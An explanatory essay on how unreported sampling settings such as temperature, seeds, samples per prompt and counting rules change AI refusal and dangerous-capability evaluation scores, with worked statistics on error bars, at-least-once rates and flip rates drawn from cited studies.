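# Reproducibility of AI safety evaluations when sampling settings go unreported

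## How a safety test turns sampled answers into a score

Large language models write text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a range of likely continuations. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same request, sometimes refusing it once and answering it the next time. Companies and governments summarise a model's safety in single figures, such as the share of harmful requests it refuses. Such a figure depends on both the model and the sampling configuration, which is everything that determines how testers draw and count the model's answers. A score published without its configuration is hard for others to reproduce.

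A refusal evaluation measures how often a model declines harmful requests. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping with a biological or cyber attack. Both inform decisions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to judge whether a system is safe to deploy. OpenAI tests GPT-5.6 for disallowed content without the finished product's safeguards, to check that the model's underlying behaviour meets the company's safety standard. Anthropic publishes the cyber scores of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and its estimate of catastrophic risk in the same model report (a developer's published account of a model and its tests, also called a system card). If a score changes with a setting that nobody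 reported, any decision based on that score depends partly on that setting.

### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose a refusal evaluation contains a request for a convincing phishing email. The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain in a tutorial on randomness in AI agents. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

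pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. An invented case with only three possible opening tokens shows how much this can matter:

| Opening token | Score | Probability at T = 1.0 | Probability at T = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 2 | 0.665 | 0.964 |
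| "Sure" | 1 | 0.245 | 0.034 |
| "First" | 0 | 0.090 | 0.001 |

At temperature 1.0 about one answer in three opens with something other than "Sorry". At 0.3 it is about one in 28. The model and its scores are identical in both columns. (An answer that opens with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal further on, so the opening token tilts the result without settling it.)

Testers can also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens instead. Holtzman and colleagues wanted to avoid both the repetitive loops that GPT-2 produced when methods searched for the most probable text and the incoherent text it produced under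 unrestricted sampling.

The effect of top-p depends on the temperature. In the example, with a top-p of 0.9 applied after the temperature, "Sorry" and "Sure" have a combined probability of 0.910 at temperature 1.0, so top-p drops "First" and the other two rise to 0.731 and 0.269. At temperature 0.3, "Sorry" alone exceeds 0.9, so every answer opens with it.

The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The seed is the number that starts it. If the probabilities are laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, the generator picks a point on that line. If it picks 0.80, the answer at temperature 1.0 opens with "Sure", because "Sorry" covers the line only up to 0.665. At temperature 0.3, "Sorry" extends to 0.964, so the same point gives "Sorry". A seed is therefore useful to a second tester only if they also know the temperature, top-p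 value, model and prompt.

The model adds the chosen token to the text, computes new scores, and repeats the cycle until the answer ends or reaches a length limit. A different early token changes all later scores. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of 20 tokens.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Testers usually request it by setting the temperature to 0, which software treats as a special case because the sampling formula divides by the temperature. In principle, greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, but the systems that serve models to users can still introduce differences.

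### From answers to a refusal rate

A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, then labels the answer. For example, in *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four fairly small models with downloadable weights. A separate language model labeled each answer a refusal, partial help with caveats or warnings, or compliance. A program took the first of these labels to appear in the grader's reply and discarded the answer if it found none, which happened in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

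The refusal rate can depend heavily on how a tester counts partial answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first of Larsen's two graders marked 83.1% of answers as refusals, 10.9% as partial and 5.9% as compliance. From the same labels, a tester would publish a refusal rate of 94% if partial answers counted as refusals and 83% if they didn't.

Developers often measure whether answers are harmless, which is close to measuring refusal but not identical. OpenAI's "not_unsafe" metric is the share of answers that contain nothing its policies disallow, and OpenAI described language models as the graders in its account of GPT-5. A model can score well on such a metric without refusing, by giving a harmless answer to a dangerous question. Anthropic likewise refers to "harmless response rates" for Claude Opus 5.

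The harness is the software that sends the prompts, collects the answers and calls the grader. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source example with ready-made parts for prompting, tool use and grading by a model. Its *Options* page lists settings that include temperature, top-p, seed, length limits and the number of times to repeat each prompt, which is 1 by default. The seed option works with only some providers, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral but not Anthropic. In the usual statistical sense, an item is one prompt or task and a sample is one answer drawn for it, but Inspect's documentation calls the item a "sample" and each repeat an "epoch". A log of 500 "samples" with four epochs therefore holds 2,000 answers.

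Testers who sample several answers per item need a rule for combining them. The mean rate is the share of all samples that show the behaviour being tested. The at-least-once rate is the share of items on which the behaviour appears in at least one of k samples. Suppose a tester draws ten answers to each of 100 harmful prompts, and 20 of the 1,000 answers comply. The mean compliance rate is 2%, and the tester can truthfully write that the model refused 98% of the time. If those 20 answers all came from two prompts, the at-least-once rate is also 2%. If they came from 20 different prompts, it is 20%, and someone who asked ten times would have got harmful help with a fifth of the requests. The mean rate is more useful when the concern is ordinary users, and the at-least-once rate when it is persistent ones.

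### Tests of dangerous capability

Some dangerous-capability evaluations consist of questions, but many now give a task to an agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools. For example, the agent might be given access to a copy of a vulnerable server and told to read a protected file. The model samples each command token by token, just as it samples an answer to a question. The harness runs the command in a sealed environment and adds the result to the text, and the loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, stops or hits a preset limit. A program can then check whether the agent obtained the file's contents.

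When a test has the model issue commands, randomness accumulates over the run. Hydari and Iqbal point out that one different token can become a different command, and the rest of the run then depends on what that command returns. Fixing the random seed does not remove all the variation, because a live web page or a database can still change between runs.

The sampling configuration of an agent test includes its budget and number of attempts. The Inspect harness lets testers cap the tokens, messages, running time or dollar cost of each item, and for many models testers also choose how much reasoning to allow before an answer. When a test measures task success, its results may be reported as pass@k, which EvalScope, another harness, defines as the probability of passing at least once in k generations. EvalScope reports the mean by default.

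Testers of dangerous capabilities also have a reason to look for favourable settings. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, attempts and compute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union) warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that a test without effective elicitation can seriously misestimate what a model can do. A single attempt on a small budget can miss an ability that a patient attacker would find, much as a single answer per prompt can miss a rare harmful reply. The network advises testers to record each setting they tried and discarded as well as the final one.

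Scores also depend on how testers count refusals. Outside testers of Claude Fable 5 found that its safeguards blocked many tasks and passed some of them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, published only scores that combined both models' answers. When every refusal counts as a failure, a low score reflects the safeguards at least as much as the model's ability.

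### Repeatability, reproducibility and robustness

A result is repeatable if the same team gets the same score, within a stated margin, when it reruns the test with the same settings. It is reproducible if another team can get that score from the published description. A conclusion is robust if it holds under reasonable changes to the settings, for example if a new model still refuses more often than its predecessor when the temperature rises from 0.3 to 1.0.

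Other writers use different definitions. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) gives those used in metrology, the science of measurement, where repeatability is the precision of measurements under the same conditions and reproducibility is their precision under different conditions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls a result "reproduced" when a different team gets it with the original authors' materials, and "replicated" when that team builds its own. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records that it previously used the two words the other way round. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) calls work "robust" when it holds up under a different analysis of the same data. A claim that a safety test is "reproducible"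 could mean any of these things.

Repeatability is the easiest form of reproducibility to achieve and probably the least informative. A team that controls its own machines can fix the seed and get a score of 98.0% every time, while a different seed might give 96%. The identical scores show that the software is stable, but not what other answers the model will give users.

Researchers in neighbouring fields have often struggled to reproduce results from published descriptions. Belz and colleagues collected attempts to repeat language-processing results under the original conditions. Of 513 pairs of original and repeated scores, 77 matched exactly, and the repeated score was lower in 258 of the other 436. Pineau and colleagues cite a study by Raff of 255 machine-learning papers, in which 85% of results could be replicated when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors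 who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, so the gap probably overstates how much their help mattered. Still, Pineau and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the field's problem lies more in its reporting than in its results. None of this evidence comes from safety tests of today's models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings", a statement added six days after publication.

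### What a reader needs to repeat "98%"

A model report might say, "The model refused 98% of harmful requests." Checking this claim would require the facts in the left column below. The right column gives the corresponding entries from Larsen, whose disclosure is unusually complete.

| Missing fact | Why the 98% depends on it | Larsen's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and serving software | Providers can run one model at different numerical precision | Four named models on vLLM 0.6.3 |
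| Prompts | Harder prompts lower the score | 876, from AdvBench and HarmBench |
| System prompt and safeguards | Either can stop answers that the bare model would give | No system prompt |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | They reshape the probabilities | 0.0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0; no top-p or top-k cut |
| Seeds | They start the draws | 42 to 46 |
| Length limit | A cut-off answer may earn a different label | 512 tokens |
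| Samples per prompt and counting rule | Mean and at-least-once rates can differ widely | 20 per model, with three labels |
| Grader and its instructions | Graders draw the line at different places | Two named models, with rubric and temperatures |
| Dropped answers | Dropping them changes the total | Unreadable labels, under 0.1% |

Some of these entries matter even to readers who don't plan to rerun anything. OpenAI builds its current disallowed-content test from deliberately difficult conversations and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so scoring 98% on it would be a very different achievement from scoring 98% on easy prompts. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, compared with access through Anthropic's programming interface without a system prompt, so a score from one setting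 does not carry over to the other.

Official guidance calls for much of this information but is recent and has gaps. NIST, the US standards institute, wrote in its January 2026 draft guidance on automated testing that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires reproducible model evaluations, as the International Network notes. In its own document, the network tells testers to justify their temperature, top-p and top-k, record the provider and the safeguards, and state how they combined repeated trials. But the document excludes refusal testing and leaves the special problems of agent tests to other publications.

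## What statistics says about a score whose sampling settings are unknown

Suppose a model report gives a refusal rate of 90% on 200 harmful prompts but does not describe the sampling. Arithmetic alone can bound some of the error in that rate and show which questions about it cannot be answered until the developer publishes more.

### Two sources of error in a mean rate

Let pᵢ be the probability that a single sample for item i shows the behaviour being tested, here compliance with a harmful request. (In the softmax formula, pᵢ was the probability of a token.) It depends on the model and the whole sampling configuration. The true mean rate is the average of the pᵢ. Testers never observe the pᵢ directly, so they draw K samples for each of n items and estimate the mean rate from the share of compliant answers.

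The estimate can miss because the model's answers vary. One answer to item i is like the toss of a biased coin, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of K independent answers has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. The estimate can also miss because prompts vary, since another 200 prompts of the same kind would have had different pᵢ. These two variances add up, by a standard result known as the law of total variance. Averaging over n independently drawn items divides the total by n:

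Var(mean rate) = (Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K) / n

Var(p) measures how much the pᵢ vary across items, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance of a single answer. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the score.

For example, suppose the model never complies with five prompts in six and complies 60% of the time with the sixth. The mean compliance rate is then 10%, Var(p) is 0.05 and E[p(1 − p)] is 0.04. With 200 prompts, the standard errors in percentage points are:

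| What the score describes | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts of this kind | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| These 200 prompts only | 1.4 | 0.45 |

In the lower row, the items are treated as fixed, so Var(p) drops out of the formula. In the upper row, taking ten times as many samples reduces the standard error only a little, and even an unlimited number would leave it at about 1.6 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, so a refusal rate of 90% from single samples is compatible with a rate anywhere from 86% to 94% for prompts of this kind.

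The mathematics is old, but evaluators of language models had made little use of it before Miller (2024) set it out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller advised raising K, the number of samples per item, until E[p(1 − p)]/K is small compared with Var(p), after which only more items help. In Miller's example, where the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two samples per item remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number removes more than two thirds. Miller also warned that the formula assumes independent items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. A refusal test that contains many rewordings of one request would have the same problem.

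At K = 1, the two variances add up to m(1 − m), where m is the mean rate. A reader who knows only the score and n can therefore work out the 2.1 points, which is also the maximum standard error at any larger K (given independent items). Not even the tester can work out the 1.4 points, because one answer per prompt doesn't show how the total divides between the two variances. For example, if every prompt had a compliance probability of 10%, a rerun on the same prompts would have a standard error of 2.1 points, but if 20 prompts always got compliance and 180 never did, every rerun would give exactly 90%.

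### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the quantities in the two rows of the table benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the test. Both terms describe correct answers, but the same distinction applies to refusal rates.

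Evaluators often report a single average without saying whether they mean benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, the usual error bar, the standard deviation of the item scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the example above, suppose a second model with the same variances scores 2.5 points lower at K = 10. The gap is about four standard errors for these 200 prompts. It is only about 1.1 standard errors for all prompts of this kind, if the tester treats the two scores as independent.

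Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that testers should treat items as fixed only when performance on those particular items is the goal, as in a driving test with published questions. Safety testers mostly care about requests that are not on their list, which favors generalized accuracy. But a second team checking a published score will use the same prompts, so the fixed-item figure is the right one for reproducibility. At K = 1, the difference between two properly conducted runs has a standard error of 1.4 × √2, or 2.0 points, so a second team that got 87% instead of 90% would have no good reason to doubt the first.

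The formula for generalized accuracy also rests on the assumption that testers drew their prompts at random from a wider population, which Miller describes as hypothetical and unseen. Safety tests seldom meet this assumption, because people who write deliberately difficult prompts are not sampling from any particular population. The upper row of the table is therefore probably best read as a minimum for the uncertainty about real-world requests.

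Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider generalized linear mixed models, a method common in other fields. A simple version for a test of several models is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model + easiness of the item

The left side converts a probability into a number that can take any value. The model is "mixed" because it estimates each AI system's ability as a separate fixed quantity but treats each item's easiness as a random draw from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. Fitting everything together lets each answer contribute to the estimates for other systems and items.

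The method was tested on 22 frontier models and three question sets: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to those from plain averages but had narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the data, which evaluators can only partly check.

The most useful result here concerns two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about small tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). A set of models averaged roughly 83% on both. However, the models answered individual table questions more consistently, and the fallacy questions differed less from one another. All else equal, a rerun would therefore change the fallacy score more, which the two averages don't show. None of the three sets is a safety test, and the balance between inconsistent answers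 and differences among questions could be quite different for refusals.

### What an unknown temperature does

The variance formula treats the pᵢ as fixed. If a second team uses another temperature, the pᵢ change and so does the true mean rate, and taking more samples will not remove that difference.

A simplified case shows that greedy decoding can either raise or lower the compliance rate. Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, and the first token alone decides whether an answer complies. Greedy decoding then turns every pᵢ above one half into 1 and every pᵢ below one half into 0. In the example, the prompts with a 60% chance of compliance would now always produce it, and the overall compliance rate would rise from 10% to 16.7%. If their chance had been 40%, the rate would have fallen from 6.7% to zero. Real answers are longer and more complicated, but a reader who doesn't know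 the temperature can't even tell the direction of the difference.

Lowering the temperature does not reliably reduce the error either. In the 60% case, greedy decoding raises the standard error for all prompts of this kind from 2.1 to 2.6 points, because it turns variation within items into variation between them. Miller gives a similar example in which Var(p) triples, and advises testers not to change the temperature to reduce noise unless they want to study the model at the new setting. Experiments are needed to measure how often labels flip in practice.

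### From a mean rate to an at-least-once rate

All k independent samples for item i avoid the behaviour with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so at least one shows it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ. The at-least-once rate is the average of the latter probability over the items. The table gives this rate for three ways in which 100 prompts could produce a mean compliance rate of 2%.

| Compliance probabilities | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
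|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every prompt | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% on ten prompts, 0% on the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| 100% on two prompts, 0% on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

An even spread gives the highest at-least-once rate for a given mean, and full concentration gives the lowest. So a reader who knows only that the mean is 2% can conclude that the at-least-once rate over ten samples is between 2% and 18%. Likewise, an at-least-once rate of 18% over ten samples is consistent with any mean from 2% to 18%.

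Only per-item results can narrow these ranges. For each item, a developer would need to publish how many samples it drew and how many showed the behaviour. The prompts could stay secret. From these counts, a reader could calculate the mean rate, the at-least-once rate for any k up to K, and both parts of the variance.

Per-item results also make comparisons between models much more precise, because the same items tend to be hard for different models. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If the analyst compares only their overall scores, a difference must reach about 11 points to be significant. If the analyst compares the models item by item and averages over many samples, 2 to 4 points are enough. Testing whether a new model refuses more reliably than its predecessor requires the same kind of comparison.

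Calculating the at-least-once rate from data involves a small trap. The obvious method puts the observed share c/K into the formula, where c is the number of samples that showed the behaviour. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, pointed out that this estimate is biased. Their alternative counts subsets. Of all the ways to pick k samples from the K that the tester drew, it takes the share that contain at least one success:

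pass@k for one item = 1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Every subset of k samples is a fair example of k attempts, so the estimate is right on average. Suppose one of ten attempts succeeds and the tester wants pass@5. Half of all subsets of five contain the successful attempt, so the estimate is 50%. The obvious method gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. It understates the ability, which is the wrong direction to err in a dangerous-capability evaluation. The subset formula works only when the number of attempts, K, is at least k. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Estimating pass@100 from ten attempts would require further assumptions about how the pᵢ vary.

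The gap between the two rates can be large. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small and medium-sized open models 313 harmful questions. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. With 10,000 samples per question at temperature 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. Llama 3.1 8B also looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B with few samples but less safe after 1,000.

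The 74% may not reflect the number of samples alone, because the comparison also changes the temperature. In addition, an automatic grader labeled all the answers, and an at-least-once rate at very large k requires a very accurate grader. A grader that wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of questions at 10,000 samples per question. Still, grading errors seem unlikely to explain most of the result, because Olmo 3 7B reached only 17.9% under the same grader.

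### What zero failures can show

When a test finds no failures, the result developers would most like to report, the estimated variance is zero and the ordinary error bar has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, raised this objection to Miller's approach and also argued that such intervals are generally too narrow for small tests. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions. For zero failures in 100, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%.

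Medicine has a simpler way to interpret a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N, an approximation called the rule of three. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact expression for early trials of new treatments, where no harm among a few patients is weak evidence of safety. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes drug regulators as requiring the rule for side effects that no trial participant had, and notes that it also applies to subgroups. This matters for safety tests with many categories, because zero failures on only 20 prompts about chemical weapons are compatible with a failure rate of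 14%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a test with no failures puts the failure rate below about 0.6%. Such a result favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by a factor of about 14, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that existing tests are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones. The calculation assumes approximately independent trials, and Kaur stresses that the failure rate depends on the sampling protocol and the scoring rule as well as the model.

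When a tester draws several samples per prompt, the right value of N depends on the claim. Suppose a model never complies in ten samples on each of 100 prompts. The average compliance rate over those 100 prompts is below 0.3%, because all 1,000 answers count as trials. For the wider population of similar prompts, the limit is about 3%, because failures may be concentrated in a few prompts the tester didn't include, and repeating the same 100 can't reveal them. For any single prompt, which had only ten trials, the limit is 26%. If the tester used greedy decoding and got the same answer ten times, the repeats add no information. The result then shows that greedy decoding produces no failures on those 100 prompts, but it sets no such limit on the failure rate under random sampling. A report of "0 of 1,000" without its settings could mean any of these.

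Testers with access to a model's internals can estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with fewer samples than counting needs. Angell and colleagues make a deliberately unsafe version of a model, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model is to produce it relative to the unsafe one. This method, called importance sampling, let them estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Outside testers who can only send prompts to a company's server can't use it in this form.

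### Fixed seeds and chosen runs

Fixing the seed makes a score repeatable but no more accurate. In the running example with K = 1, the standard error for those 200 prompts is still 1.4 points, but reruns no longer show it. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle because it works only on the exact same model. Averaging over several seeds reduces the error, since each new seed adds a sample per item.

Reporting the best of several runs is worse, because it adds a bias. If the scores follow a bell curve around the true value, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard errors too high. The figure is 0.56 for two runs and 1.54 for ten. All the runs use the same prompts, so the relevant standard error is the fixed-item one, 1.4 points. If the true refusal rate were 90.0%, a developer who ran the test five times and published the best result would on average report 91.6%. Averaging the same five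 runs would give an unbiased result with a standard error of 0.6 points.

Disclosing the seed wouldn't expose this, because another team could use the seed of the best run, get 91.6% again and call the result reproduced. To detect the problem, that team would need to know how many runs the developer made.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) provide data to check this theory in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran coding agents ten times per setup on 500 software-repair tasks, with three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten runs should differ by 3.1 standard deviations on average. In four of the setups, the gap was 3.0 to 3.6 standard deviations. Across all twelve setups, the gap ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and runs differed even at temperature 0.

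Their figures also show that reruns miss much of the uncertainty in a score. One agent averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. As an estimate of the agent's score on new tasks of the same kind, a single run has a standard error of √(0.314 × 0.686 / 500), or 2.1 points, which is more than twice the standard deviation between runs.

### Which choices of k make a model look safer

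The direction depends on what the tester counts as well as on k.

| Test | An item counts if | Model looks safer with |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model complies at least once in k samples | Small k |
| Refusal | The model refuses at least once in k samples | Large k |
| Dangerous capability | The agent succeeds at least once in k attempts | Small k |
| Dangerous capability | The agent succeeds in all k attempts | Large k |

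The second row shows an easy mistake. A harness that scores a refusal as 1 and applies pass@k will report the share of prompts that the model refused at least once. A model with a 50% chance of refusing each harmful request would score 99.9% at k = 10. The share of prompts refused in all k samples is a stricter and more useful figure, and for this model it is 0.1%.

Majority voting can also make a model look safer than it is. If a model has a 20% chance of complying with each prompt and the tester keeps the most common label from 11 samples, the measured compliance rate drops from 20% to about 1%. Wang notes that majority voting changes the expected score, unlike averaging.

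One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. The tasks were harmless repairs, but if they had been cyberattacks, a developer reporting on dangerous capabilities could have truthfully published any of the three numbers. The 52.9% would matter most to an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked.

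A large k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, doesn't guarantee a demanding test, because the best temperature depends on k. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, where more varied answers gave more chances to succeed. Reporting pass@100 at temperature 0.2 would have understated what that model could do.

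## Experiments on refusal tests that vary temperature and seed

Larsen's study, revised in October 2026, is one of the most detailed experiments on how temperature and seed affect refusals, because it tests the same prompts at several temperatures with several seeds. About a quarter of the prompts received more than one label across these runs. The overall refusal rate varied far less, because changes on individual prompts can cancel out.

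### An experiment with 70,080 answers

Larsen used 876 prompts, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. All were plain requests, without the extra text that attackers add to get past a model's safety training. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B each answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. The grader labeled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance.

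A flip is a change in a prompt's label when only the sampling configuration or the run changes. A prompt counts as flipping if even one of its 20 labels differs from the rest. Larsen also defines a stability index, which takes account of how often the labels differ:

stability index = answers with the most common label / all answers to that prompt

A prompt with 19 refusals and one partial answer flips, but its index is still 0.95. A prompt with 12 refusals, five partial answers and three compliant ones has an index of 0.60. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8.

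On average, 24.9% of prompts flipped and 10.2% were unstable. The table gives each model's share of flipped prompts, first over all 20 answers and then over the five answers at each temperature, which differ only in seed.

| Model | All 20 answers | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
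| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Average | 24.9% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% |

Flips became more common as the temperature rose, but unevenly. Llama's rate more than quadrupled between temperatures 0 and 1.0, while that of Qwen 3 hardly changed above 0.3. (The flips at temperature 0 come from the serving software and the grader.)

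For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also measured how often a single answer's label matched the majority label of the five answers at the same temperature. They matched on 98.7% of prompts under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Using three answers instead of one raised agreement at temperature 1.0 to 94.8%. Larsen therefore recommends one answer per prompt for greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at high ones.

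### What lies behind the 25%

The flip rate falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. More than half of the flipping prompts therefore moved only between refusal and partial help. Many safety tests use only two labels, so 11% to 18% is the fairer comparison for them.

The flip rate also rises with the number of answers drawn per prompt, as an at-least-once rate does. A prompt with a 2% chance of an unusual label will flip in about 10% of sets of five answers and 33% of sets of 20. The first column of the table would be higher than the others for this reason alone. Flip rates from studies that draw different numbers of answers are therefore not directly comparable.

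Most of the instability comes from copyright requests. Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Models complied with 46% of the copyright requests. The category figures do not quite match the totals, because copyright, hacking and misinformation together would give about 132 unstable prompts, while the highest total reported for any model is about 125, but copyright requests clearly dominate despite this discrepancy. A test of requests for weapons or malware would probably have a much lower flip rate, and a flip on such a request would matter more than one on a request for copyrighted text.

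Temperature has a statistically significant but small effect, with a Kendall's W of 0.038. W runs from 0, when prompts show no shared ordering of the temperatures, to 1, when the ordering is the same for every prompt. The p-value is below 0.001 mainly because the test covers 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. But W may understate the effect on difficult prompts, since a prompt that always gets the same label produces a tie among all temperatures, which pulls W toward zero. The average stability index fell only from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at 1.0, probably because temperature had no effect on most prompts and a considerable effect on a few.

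Larsen also reports that, within each model, prompts with more compliance were less stable (correlations of −0.47 to −0.70), and suggests that models "waver" on borderline requests. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because when a model refuses most prompts every time, almost any compliance means that a prompt's label has changed.

The agreement figures have a different weakness, which is that each answer helps determine the label it is checked against. The "ground truth" for each prompt is the majority label of five answers, and the tested answer is one of those five. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and complies the other half, a fresh answer would match the majority label 50% of the time, but an answer taken from the five would match it 69% of the time on average.

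If a tester picks one of five answers at random, the chance that it has the majority label equals the stability index for those five, so single-answer agreement is not separate evidence of stability. Under the study's other grader, the index values at temperature 1.0 therefore give single-answer agreement of 93% for Llama and Qwen 2.5, 95% for Qwen 3 and 96% for Gemma.

The same overlap is more serious in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which repeated a safety audit ten times and compared averages of fewer runs with the ten-run average. For models with their safety training intact, a single run was typically 8.3 points away on a 100-point scale, and an average of nine runs was 0.9 points away. The paper concludes that ten runs bring the score within about one point. But the nine runs are also among the ten, so the two averages always differ by one ninth of the distance between the omitted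 run and the ten-run average, and 8.3 / 9 is about 0.9. If the runs follow a bell curve, the ten-run average has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

### Flips on single prompts and the overall refusal rate

Suppose that, in a test of 876 prompts, 50 responses change from refusal to compliance between two runs and 48 change the other way. Then 11% of the labels have changed, but the refusal rate has moved by only 0.2 percentage points.

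Larsen's data allow a rough estimate of how much the total varies by chance. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, 23.6% of prompts flipped over five seeds, and on average 7.4% of a prompt's labels differed from its majority label. The formula for a fixed set of prompts gives a standard error of about 0.8 points for one run over all 876 prompts. Two runs with different seeds would usually agree to within about two points, even though many individual prompts flip. A test with 100 similar prompts would have a standard error of about 2.5 points.

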